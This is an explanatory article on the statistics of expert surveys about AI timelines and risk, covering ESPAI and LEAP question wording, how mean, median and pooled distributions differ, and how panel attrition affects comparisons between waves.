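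Some respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander doubts that this explains much. The judges considered that ChatGPT had achieved five of the other tasks about three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. It seems more likely that many respondents didn't know how far other areas of AI had come. Either way, a change in the expected date of something machines can already do is hard to interpret. Such tasks still count towards averages like the one-year shift in dates that AI Impacts reported for 32 tasks between 2022 and 2023.

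When a survey is repeated, a question about a fixed period refers to a later date. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2043 in the 2023 survey, so a researcher who answered 30% both times moved their forecast seven years later. Analysts can convert the answers into calendar years, but they can't tell whether the researcher reconsidered or habitually says 30% for anything 20 years away.

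The standard of comparison can also change. HLMI has to outperform "human workers", who mostly worked without AI in 2016, but a translator or programmer today may use it for much of the day. If respondents compare unaided machines with people who have AI tools, the standard rises whenever the tools improve, and HLMI might never seem to arrive. The standard stays roughly constant if they imagine people working without AI. The wording allows both readings, and the share of respondents who choose each may change from one wave to the next.

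The Forecasting Research Institute prevented this in LEAP by fixing the standard at how well professionals performed in 2025. That will work well for a few years, but by 2045 panelists may struggle to remember how good a 90th-percentile lawyer was in 2025, and some occupations will have no 2025 standard because they didn't exist then. A precise definition also has more details that can go out of date. For example, the limit of five times the cost of human labour assumes that people still do enough of the work for it to have a going rate.

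Survey organisers can replace an ageing question and keep the results comparable over time if they use both versions for a while and assign them at random. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents its original extinction question, which has no time limit, and others a new version that asked about the next 100 years. The median was 5% for both, and the mean was 16.2% for the original and 14.4% for the new one. If AI Impacts ever drops the original, it will know roughly how much of any change in the results comes from the new wording. The same method would work for a definition of HLMI that specifies whether the human workers have AI tools. Each version would get fewer answers, so the results would be noisier in the years when both were running.

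## Questions settled by the panel's own later opinion

LEAP's definition of AGI is precise, but no official body will announce that a system has met it, and experts may disagree about whether one has. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore leaves the decision to its own panel. In the eighth wave, it asked how likely it was that more than 50% of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

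Murphy and colleagues plan to check forecasts against outside records where they can, using official employment statistics for jobs and company reports for driverless taxis. Where no such records exist, they will ask panelists, on the date in question, for their best estimate of the true answer. These estimates put a number on a vague outcome, so the institute can measure how accurate the forecasts were and award prizes.

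Some questions have no such check. When the institute first asked about AI's place on the Technological Richter Scale, in the first wave, it told panelists that the question was "inherently subjective" and would never be resolved. It offered $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of paying for accuracy.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

Another first-wave question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose the slow, moderate or rapid progress scenario at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The question described each scenario at length, and respondents gave percentages that added up to 100%.

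| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize standard |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people still make nearly all the breakthroughs | Fast improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
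| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do both in any US home, as fast as most people | Do both in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. AI has to do the work about as reliably as professionals did in 2025, and for no more than a professional's pay for the same time. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario fits best.

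When Murphy and colleagues first published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The figure for slow progress was 28%, which leaves about 49% for moderate progress. These figures are means, so they add up to 100%. The press repeated this interpretation. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the result as the odds that experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline.

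But the question hadn't asked for a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) illustrates this with an election. A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote isn't giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. That chance could be 70% or 90%, depending on how sure the forecaster is about the 55%.

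The blogger titotal raised the criticism with the institute and then explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). By early December, the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI.

### Why a share isn't a chance

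Suppose Farah thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The share who say "rapid" will then be either 100% or 0%, which averages 23% when weighted by their probabilities. Erik is certain that AI will write software as well as in the rapid scenario, while household robots remain as clumsy as in the slow one. He expects panelists to disagree about which scenario this most resembles, with 23% choosing rapid.

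Farah and Erik both answer 23%, although Farah thinks a revolution is a real possibility and Erik rules it out. Scoring their accuracy later won't help the institute tell them apart, because identical answers get identical scores.

As titotal points out, whether Farah should answer 23% depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error on such questions, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes. If it instead penalised the size of the error, Farah's best answer would be 0%, because that is the more likely result.

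The original interpretation works for Farah because she expects the panel to be unanimous either way. For most people, the answer should combine three beliefs:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share who would then say "rapid") + (chance of no rapid progress × share who would say "rapid" anyway)

Someone might expect 85% of panelists to recognise rapid progress, and 20% to say "rapid" even if progress was slower. If they give rapid progress a 23% chance, they should answer 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%. An answer of 23% would mean they thought the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%. The answer can also be lower than the chance it implies. If only 60% of panelists would recognise rapid progress and nobody would claim it wrongly, an answer of 23% would imply a chance of about 38%.

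A unanimous panel in 2030 seems unlikely, since readers couldn't agree in 2025 on how demanding even the slow scenario was. Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI, and objected that there was no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered that case, since someone who expected less progress could still choose slow as the nearest scenario. The same author said some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved.

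It is also unclear whether respondents answered the question they were asked. The question is three and a half pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, and the answers, three percentages that add up to 100%, look like probabilities. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had misremembered the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. titotal suspects many others misread it too, since the researchers behind the report had described it in different ways.

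The corrected sentence accurately describes what the institute asked, but it can't fully fix the result, because some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities and others predicted shares. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied that its main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence and don't depend on this question. titotal accepted that, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions in the first three waves were about AI progress in general. Many readers would look for this question first.

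The same wording causes less trouble when the outcome is an opinion. In the second wave, the institute asked what share of the expert panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that made-up information, shallow reasoning or poor long-term memory was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. People who want to know whether experts will still consider these limitations serious can use the forecast share directly.

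### Asking about a majority

The eighth-wave question about AGI also depends on the panel's later opinion, but there the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. If it had asked about rapid progress in the same way, it could have told Farah and Erik apart.

| What the forecaster believes | Expected share who say "rapid" | Chance that a majority say "rapid" |
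|---|---|---|
| 23% chance that everyone will say "rapid", otherwise nobody (Farah) | 23% | 23% |
| Certain that 23% will say "rapid" (Erik) | 23% | 0% |
| 23% chance of rapid progress, which 85% would recognise; 20% would say "rapid" anyway | 35% | 23% |
| Certain that 45% will say "rapid" | 45% | 0% |
| Certain that 55% will say "rapid" | 55% | 100% |

The third row shows the main advantage of a majority rule. A minority of panelists who misjudge the situation will change the share but not which side has the majority, so the forecaster's answer is the same as their belief about rapid progress.

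If most of the panel could be wrong together, the chance that it declares rapid progress can differ from the chance that rapid progress happens. In an example by titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of declaring it if it doesn't. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

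A majority rule exaggerates small differences between forecasters when the panel's opinion is likely to be evenly divided. The two forecasters in the last two rows barely disagree about how the panel will vote, but one must answer 0% and the other 100%. In practice, few people would be so certain, so their answers would be closer together, but the rule would still exaggerate the difference. It also works less well with three options, because there may be no option with more than half the votes.

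Under a majority rule, LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI is a forecast of when more than half of the panel will be convinced, which could be years after the first members are. An expert who thinks a qualifying system will go on sale in 2045, but that sceptical colleagues will need five years to accept it, should answer 2050, as should one who expects the system itself in 2050 and immediate agreement.

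### How well people guess their peers' views

Both kinds of question require forecasters to predict other people's opinions. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, tested how well experts do this. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated how likely it was that such minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer among others in their field.

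| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

Only the AI experts were clearly wrong, and they guessed too low. The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, but their error could be due to chance. The philosophers and other academics were only slightly too low. The forecasters guessed twice the true figure, but there were only seven of them.

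In four of the five groups, the average guess was between 30% and 34%, although the true medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of what experts in general think but little idea of how their own group differed. Caviola and Saad suggest that participants may have believed they had special insight, or that people who expect digital minds soon may hesitate to say so in public. They also suspect that people who predict early dates were more willing to take the survey and that participants didn't allow for this.

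LEAP's panelists have a somewhat different task, because they are predicting what people will say in 2030. Everyone will have seen what AI can do by then, and this shared evidence may make opinions easier to guess. But the panelists also have to allow for five years of change, whereas participants in the digital minds survey were guessing their peers' answers to the same survey. An error of 18 percentage points would be large for a result like LEAP's 23%.

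### The case for asking about other people

In an exchange with titotal, Karger defended the approach with the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob, who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say still gets useful information from him, and the institute can reward him for being right. But as titotal replied, one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If he answers 50%, he may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that his colleagues choose at random.

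Another defence, from a commenter on titotal's post, is that people may be franker about others than about themselves. An employee of an AI company might be reluctant to call the company's forecasts hype, but willing to predict that most experts will. The commenter also mentioned the Bayesian truth serum, a method that asks people for both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The first-wave question asked only for the prediction, so the institute couldn't have used this method on it.

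The results from Caviola and Saad count against the argument that people answer more frankly when asked about others, at least for that topic. The AI experts' own median was 50%, but they expected their colleagues to say 32%. If people keep bold views to themselves, their colleagues can't take those views into account, and asking about others will produce the more cautious number. Asking about others might work better where people have more reason to hide their own opinion than they do in a research survey.

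Organisers can also score forecasters against one another's present views, without waiting for a later vote. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such comparisons among the ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take many years to resolve. The institute was considering reciprocal scoring for LEAP but had not used such methods to resolve any question in the first three waves. Forecasters who all make the same error can still score well under reciprocal scoring.

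titotal proposed replacing the first-wave question with three others. Panelists would estimate the chance of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The first answer couldn't be scored but would show what experts believe, and the other two could be checked in 2030. This would take panelists longer, but it is the better design because nobody would have to infer a belief about AI from a prediction about a vote.

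In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to assume particular progress scenarios and estimate the risks under each. This doesn't require panelists to predict a vote, but someone will still have to decide which scenario came true before the institute can score the answers.

### Who will be on the future panel

Different people may be answering in 2030, so even perfect knowledge of today's panelists wouldn't be enough to predict the result. The first-wave question described the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. But of the 339 experts in the report on the first three waves, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. If the panel's makeup changes significantly, or the panel is no longer available, the institute has promised to recruit another with the original proportions.

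Suppose 60% of computer scientists and 20% of everyone else will say that progress was rapid. If computer scientists make up 40% of respondents, 36% of all respondents will say so, but if they make up 22%, only 29% will. The difference would be smaller if the fields agreed more closely, as they mostly did in the first three waves. Matching the proportions of each field also won't correct for the departure of members who have lost interest in AI.

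The problem is much greater for AGI. The experts' average age was about 40 in 2025, so many of them will have retired by 2050, and hardly any will be alive in 2100. Panelists who forecast whether a majority will agree by then are mostly predicting the opinions of people the institute hasn't yet recruited, many of whom haven't been born.

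## How many answers become one number

After each survey wave, the organisers usually combine hundreds of answers into one published figure. The method they use can change that figure by years, and occasionally by centuries.

Suppose five researchers each name the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, and their answers are 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2200. The median is 2045. The mean is 2074, which is later than four of the five answers. Replacing 2200 with 2500 would raise the mean but not change the median.

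This happens with dates because a forecast can't be earlier than today but can be any number of years away. In the 2023 ESPAI, a few enormous answers evidently raised the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000, according to Adamczewski's tables, while the median was 50.

The choice between median and mean can also decide whether two groups seem to agree. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this was 2050 in both groups, but the mean was 2101 for the researchers and 2179 for the public. The means differ because the public's late answers were later than the researchers'. The medians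 compare typical views more fairly, but they hide this difference.

A median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Five researchers who said 2044, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2046 would have a median of 2045, but so could five whose answers were decades apart. A median date should be reported with some measure of spread. In the 2023 survey, the median time to a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 20 years, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years.

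### What to do with "never"

A median can include answers of "never" if they count as later than any date, as in the AIMS forecasts, but a mean can't, because there is no number to add. If the researcher above who answered 2200 had said "never" instead, the median of the five answers would still be 2045, but excluding that researcher would lower it to 2040. If three of the five say "never", the median is "never", and the organisers should report it that way.

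In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, people asked to give years by which AI might have subjective experience couldn't answer "never". A separate question asked how likely "never" was, and the researchers surveyed gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 29%. Anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance has no year by which the chance reaches 90%, but they still had to enter one. The team warns that this may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

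Asking for the chance that an event will happen by particular years lets analysts include people who think it never will. Those people answer 0% for every year, and analysts can average that with everyone else's answers. However, asking this way also tends to produce later forecasts.

### Probabilities that must add up to 100%

Medians fail in a different way when people divide 100% among several outcomes. Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines give these chances to slow, moderate and rapid progress:

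| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Hugo | 10% | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Ines | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The medians total only 60% because each comes from a different person. Ines gave the median answer for slow progress, Gita for moderate and Hugo for rapid. Means always total 100% if every person's answers do.

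When each respondent divides 100% among several outcomes, the median answers may not add up to 100%. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports medians of 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 2% for extremely bad. These total 75%, so they don't form a joint forecast. Analysts could scale the medians up to total 100%, but that would give "extremely bad" less than 3% even if a sizeable minority had rated it far higher.

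For this reason Murphy and colleagues report means for two LEAP questions about overall scenarios, one on slow, moderate and rapid progress and one on the Technological Richter Scale. They use medians for most of the others. The difference can be small. The mean answer for the rapid scenario was 23% and the median 20%, with the middle half of the experts between 10% and 30%.

Means are also much safer for percentages than for dates, since no answer can exceed 100%. In a panel of 250 experts, one person switching from 0% to 100% moves the mean by 0.4 percentage points. But a mean can still misrepresent what people think. Gita, Hugo and Ines each had a clear favourite, yet the means in the table look like the forecast of somebody with no idea what will happen.

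### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a year

ESPAI's dates are neither the median nor the mean of the dates respondents gave. AI Impacts calculates them in four steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points. They use the *gamma distribution*, whose curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. The software looks for the pair that makes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible.
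3. For every future year, they take the mean of the heights of all the curves.
4. They read off the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%.

A gamma curve can come very close to the answers in the first step. One that passes through 50% at 20 years gives 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50 years.

Analysts need the curves because half of the respondents give years and the other half give chances. They can't average "20 years" with "30%", but they can average two curves. In 2023 they combined 1,714 people's answers about HLMI this way and got a combined forecast of 2047.

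The averaged curve is a *pooled distribution*, and the year in which it reaches 50% can differ from the median of the individual dates. Suppose Gita, Hugo and Ines now forecast HLMI:

| Chance of HLMI by | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| 2050 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 2100 | 99% | 95% | 20% | 71% | 95% |

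Gita reaches 50% in about 2035, Hugo in 2040 and Ines in, say, 2150. The median of their dates is 2040, but the averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until 2050 because Ines's 0% answers lower the average. It would still reach 50% in 2050 if her date were 2500, since she would still give 0% for that year. Averaging curves includes sceptics' views but limits the effect of any one extreme date.

The averaged curve can also give an earlier date than the median answer. Among people who gave years for HLMI in 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but their averaged curve reached 50% after 17.

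Sceptics have much more influence farther along the curve. Once Gita and Hugo are both certain, the average is 67% plus a third of Ines's probability, so it can't reach 80% until she gives HLMI a 40% chance. If her date is 2500, that could take another four centuries. Sceptics have the same effect on the published ESPAI curves. By AI Impacts' method, the chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

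### Other curves and other averages

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to find out how much these choices matter, and AI Impacts published his report in December 2024. The code is open source, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so anyone can repeat the analysis or try another one.

He first criticises the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two sensible points exactly, but usually not three. Someone might expect a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 500, perhaps because they think AI will come either soon or after a very long delay. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 35 years and practically 100% long before year 500.

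The fitting method makes this worse. Squared error treats a gap of five percentage points the same everywhere, but recording 50% as 55% barely changes a forecast, while recording 99% as 94% makes failure six times as likely. Squared error also adds little penalty when the curve overshoots the 90% point. The overshoot can't exceed ten points, so it adds at most 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, whereas missing the 50% point by twenty points adds 0.04. In the worst fits among people who gave years, the software matched two points and in effect ignored the 10% or 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which is odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

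He recommends *log loss* instead. If *p* is the respondent's probability at a point and *q* is the curve's, the penalty is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

summed over the three points. This grows very fast when a curve is nearly certain and the respondent wasn't. He also tried proprietary "flexible" curves of his own, which pass through all three points exactly.

Switching to log loss, the flexible curves or other standard families such as the Weibull changed the averaged curve little. This is probably because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little. The gamma curve therefore represents some individuals' views poorly, but using it does little to distort ESPAI's published dates.

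Replacing the mean of the curves with their median makes a bigger difference. In the example, the median curve is Hugo's, which starts level with the mean and then rises well above it. Adamczewski found a similar pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations he examined. In each case, the median gives lower chances than the mean for early years and higher chances for late ones, so it makes the group look surer about the timing.

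| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for full automation is from his table. AI Impacts published 2116.)

The shift in HLMI from 2047 to 2073 in the last row comes almost entirely from merging the two questions, not from a better average. When he keeps the questions apart, his curves and his average give 50% years very similar to the published ones. The average does have a large effect on the 80% column, where the date moves from 2843 to 2103. A change of wording can't explain that move, because the HLMI answers alone give 2110.

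Opinion on full automation is split. For 2080 and 2100, respondents' curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a mean of about 50% describes hardly any of them. The median can jump from low to high as soon as the cluster near 100% becomes the larger one. A chart of all the answers represents these views better than either average.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because the median of the probabilities in each year and the median of the years at each probability produce the same curve, so analysts don't have to choose between combining probabilities and combining years. With the mean, the two methods produce different curves, and if analysts averaged years, the enormous entries would push every date almost infinitely far into the future.

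He also considered averaging *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Analysts multiply the odds from n forecasts together and take the nth root, which gives very small and very large probabilities more influence than they have in an ordinary mean. If one forecaster says 10% and another goes from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the odds method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

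That is attractive if people who say 0.1% have good grounds for it, but dangerous if they are merely overconfident. It also fails with ESPAI because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined figure zero. Analysts can cap the extremes, but the cap largely determines the answer. Limiting all answers to between about 10% and 90% gives the same result as the ordinary mean. Adamczewski considers this cap severe because half of the respondents had to name years for exactly those two probabilities.

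His firmest recommendation is about how to present the results. ESPAI's older charts shaded a 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve, showing how much the average might have changed with a different random sample of respondents. This band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people answered, even though they didn't agree any more than before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

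He therefore shades the middle half of respondents. In his combined analysis, their estimates of the chance that machines can do all human work range from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Part of this range comes from respondents answering different versions of the question, so it overstates how much they would disagree on the same version. For a short summary, he would give two years, 2048 for a 20% chance and 2103 for 80%, instead of a single year in the middle. This is good advice, because "2047" sounds precise and few readers can tell that it comes from answers spread over centuries.

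### The chance of extinction

The mean and median differ most visibly on ESPAI's question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In December 2024, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio.

Ten invented answers reproduce both figures: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 75%. They add up to 183, so the mean is 18.3%, while the median is 10%. The three highest answers contribute 140 of the 183 points. No answer can go below 0% to balance one of 75%, so when most answers are low, the mean lies above the median.

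The gap between the mean and the median depends on where on the scale the answers fall. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the question by choosing a range. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Answers near the middle of the scale had room to spread in both directions, and the mean and median nearly coincided. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so their answers aren't evidence of what AI researchers think.

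A report that gives only the median or only the mean is hard to interpret, because either can hide something important. ESPAI also asks respondents to divide 100% among five long-run effects of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median for that outcome stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A year later, on the question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Here too, the median stays put and then jumps because respondents answer in round numbers.

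Medians can also conceal the effect of a question's form. In 2023 the median was 5% both for "extremely bad" outcomes and for extinction or disempowerment, but the means were 9% and 16.2%. On average, respondents gave disaster a lower probability when they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

Some critics suspect that people who type 5% mean a tiny probability. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, in which people first read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower.

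AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would type 0% or 1%, and that such answers hardly affect the results. If the person who said 1% in the invented example had meant 0.0001%, the mean would be 18.2% instead of 18.3%, and the median would still be 10%. AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These replies deal well with typing errors, but they don't show what AI researchers would say after reading about lightning. AI Impacts could test that by giving a random group the other form.

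A share of respondents is often easier to understand than an average. Portfolio combines the three versions of the 2024 question, with 1,489 answers, and reports that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers' choice of threshold can affect the impression readers get, since "half say 10% or more" and "three quarters say less than 25%" both describe these results.

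### Doubt and disagreement in one distribution

LEAP also builds pooled distributions. For many quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's three answers, then average the distributions. The pooled distribution is wide if individual experts are unsure or if they disagree with one another.

A formula called the law of total variance separates the two causes. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For a pooled distribution,

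total variance = average variance within persons + variance between persons.

The first term measures how unsure the typical expert is. The second measures how far apart the experts' central forecasts (their means) are.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each person is 10² = 100. Both forecasts are 10 points from their shared mean of 20%, so the variance between persons is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from each expert's own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. If both experts were more certain, with standard deviations of 5 points, the total would be 25 + 100 = 125, and disagreement would account for 80% of it.

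Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance, and disagreement between experts for 51%, across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that allow this calculation. If all the experts agreed on a central forecast but stayed as unsure as they are, the variance would fall by about half. The standard deviation, which is closer to what people mean by "spread", would fall by only 30%, because √0.49 = 0.7.

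Disagreement between experts accounts for more of the variance on some questions and dates than on others. In forecasts of the share of revenue from newly approved drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance for 2030 and 52% for 2040. In forecasts of the share of US working hours assisted by generative AI, it accounts for 35% for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The total standard deviation of the working-hours forecasts also grows, from 5.7 percentage points to 22, so experts are less sure of their own forecasts for the later year and also disagree more with each other.

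For 2030, the median expert forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges to go with it:

| Range for 2030 | Share of US working hours | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' 50% quantiles | 9% to 30% | Disagreement |
| Median 25% quantile to median 75% quantile | 9% to 28% | A typical expert's own doubt |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both together |

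A reader who takes 9–28% as the experts' joint range will be overconfident, because that range leaves out their disagreement. The pooled range includes this disagreement, and a quarter of the pooled distribution lies above 34.6%, nearly twice the median forecast.

The shape of a pooled distribution depends partly on the type of curve the analysts choose, because LEAP doesn't ask about the outer half of each expert's forecast (below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile). Variance squares distances, so these guessed outer parts influence it heavily. The 49% and 51% are therefore best read as "about half each". The first two ranges in the table need no curves, which is a good reason to publish them as well.

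Pooling's other weakness is that it tends to produce a wider distribution than the best forecast anyone could make from the same answers. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and five reliable forecasters, each with different evidence, all give tomorrow a 70% chance of rain. The pooled forecast is 70%, but their combined evidence should make rain more likely than that. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts gives a combined forecast that is not well calibrated. They use pooling to describe what the panel believes, which it does well, but someone betting on the outcome would want a sharper forecast.

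### Which number answers which question

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| What does a typical respondent expect? | Median of the individual answers |
| How likely is this, if every respondent's view counts equally? | Mean of the probabilities |
| How many respondents take a risk seriously? | Share above a stated threshold |
| What range of outcomes does the group as a whole consider plausible? | Quantiles of the pooled distribution |
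| How much do respondents disagree? | Middle half of their best guesses |
| How much could the luck of the sample have changed the average? | Confidence interval |

The main dispute is over how to summarize estimates of risk, where both the mean and the median have serious defenders. Suppose 100 engineers inspect a bridge. Ninety see no chance of collapse this year, and ten say the chance is 50%. The median is 0% and the mean is 5%. The median doesn't justify opening the bridge, because the ten may have noticed a crack that the others missed. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, 5% is the correct chance to use when deciding whether repairs are worth the cost.

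The case for the median is that the ten may not have noticed anything. They may have misread the question, or written 50% to mean "I don't know". The mean gives such answers full weight and gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates to be heard, while the median barely changes in either case.

So the choice depends on whether the unusual answers contain information or mistakes, and no calculation on the answers alone can show which. Someone can ask the ten engineers what they saw. LEAP's written explanations allow a similar check, but ESPAI's numbers mostly don't. For extinction, the mean of 18.3% is the better starting point for someone who must decide how much to spend on prevention and has no reason to trust one researcher over another. The median of 10% better describes what a typical researcher thinks. "Researchers put the risk at 18%" is a poor summary, because about half of them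 put it below 10%.

Headline dates from different surveys are often different statistics, without being labelled as such. ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI is the year in which a pooled distribution reaches 50%, while LEAP's 2050 for AGI is the median of individual experts' answers. This probably explains little of the gap between them, because in the 2023 ESPAI both methods gave nearly the same 50% year. The two methods also gave similar results in LEAP. For the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030, the median expert said 20% and the midpoint of the pooled distribution was 19.2%. For drugs discovered with AI in 2040, the figures were 25% and 22.8%. The methods differ more towards the ends of the distribution, so the surveys' 80% or 90% dates would need to be calculated in the same way before being compared.

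## How change between waves is measured

The mean forecast can change between waves because some people stop answering, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 people expect AGI in 2035 and 50 expect it in 2055, so the mean is 2045. By the next wave, 20 of those who said 2055 have stopped answering, and everyone else repeats their old answer. The mean falls to 2042.5, and a newspaper could mistakenly report that experts now expect AGI two and a half years sooner.

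Using the median does not avoid the problem in this case. The median starts at 2045, halfway between the two groups' answers, and drops to 2035 because 50 of the 80 people left say 2035.

Comparing the 80 with themselves gives the right result. Their mean was already 2042.5 in the first wave, so their change is zero. When people leave a panel and nobody joins, the published change has two parts:

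change in the mean = change among those who stayed + (their first-wave mean − everyone's first-wave mean)

In the example, this is 0 + (2042.5 − 2045) = −2.5 years. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If each of the 80 had moved one year later, the new mean would be 2043.5, which is 1.5 years earlier than the old mean, even though everyone who answered twice had moved to a later date.

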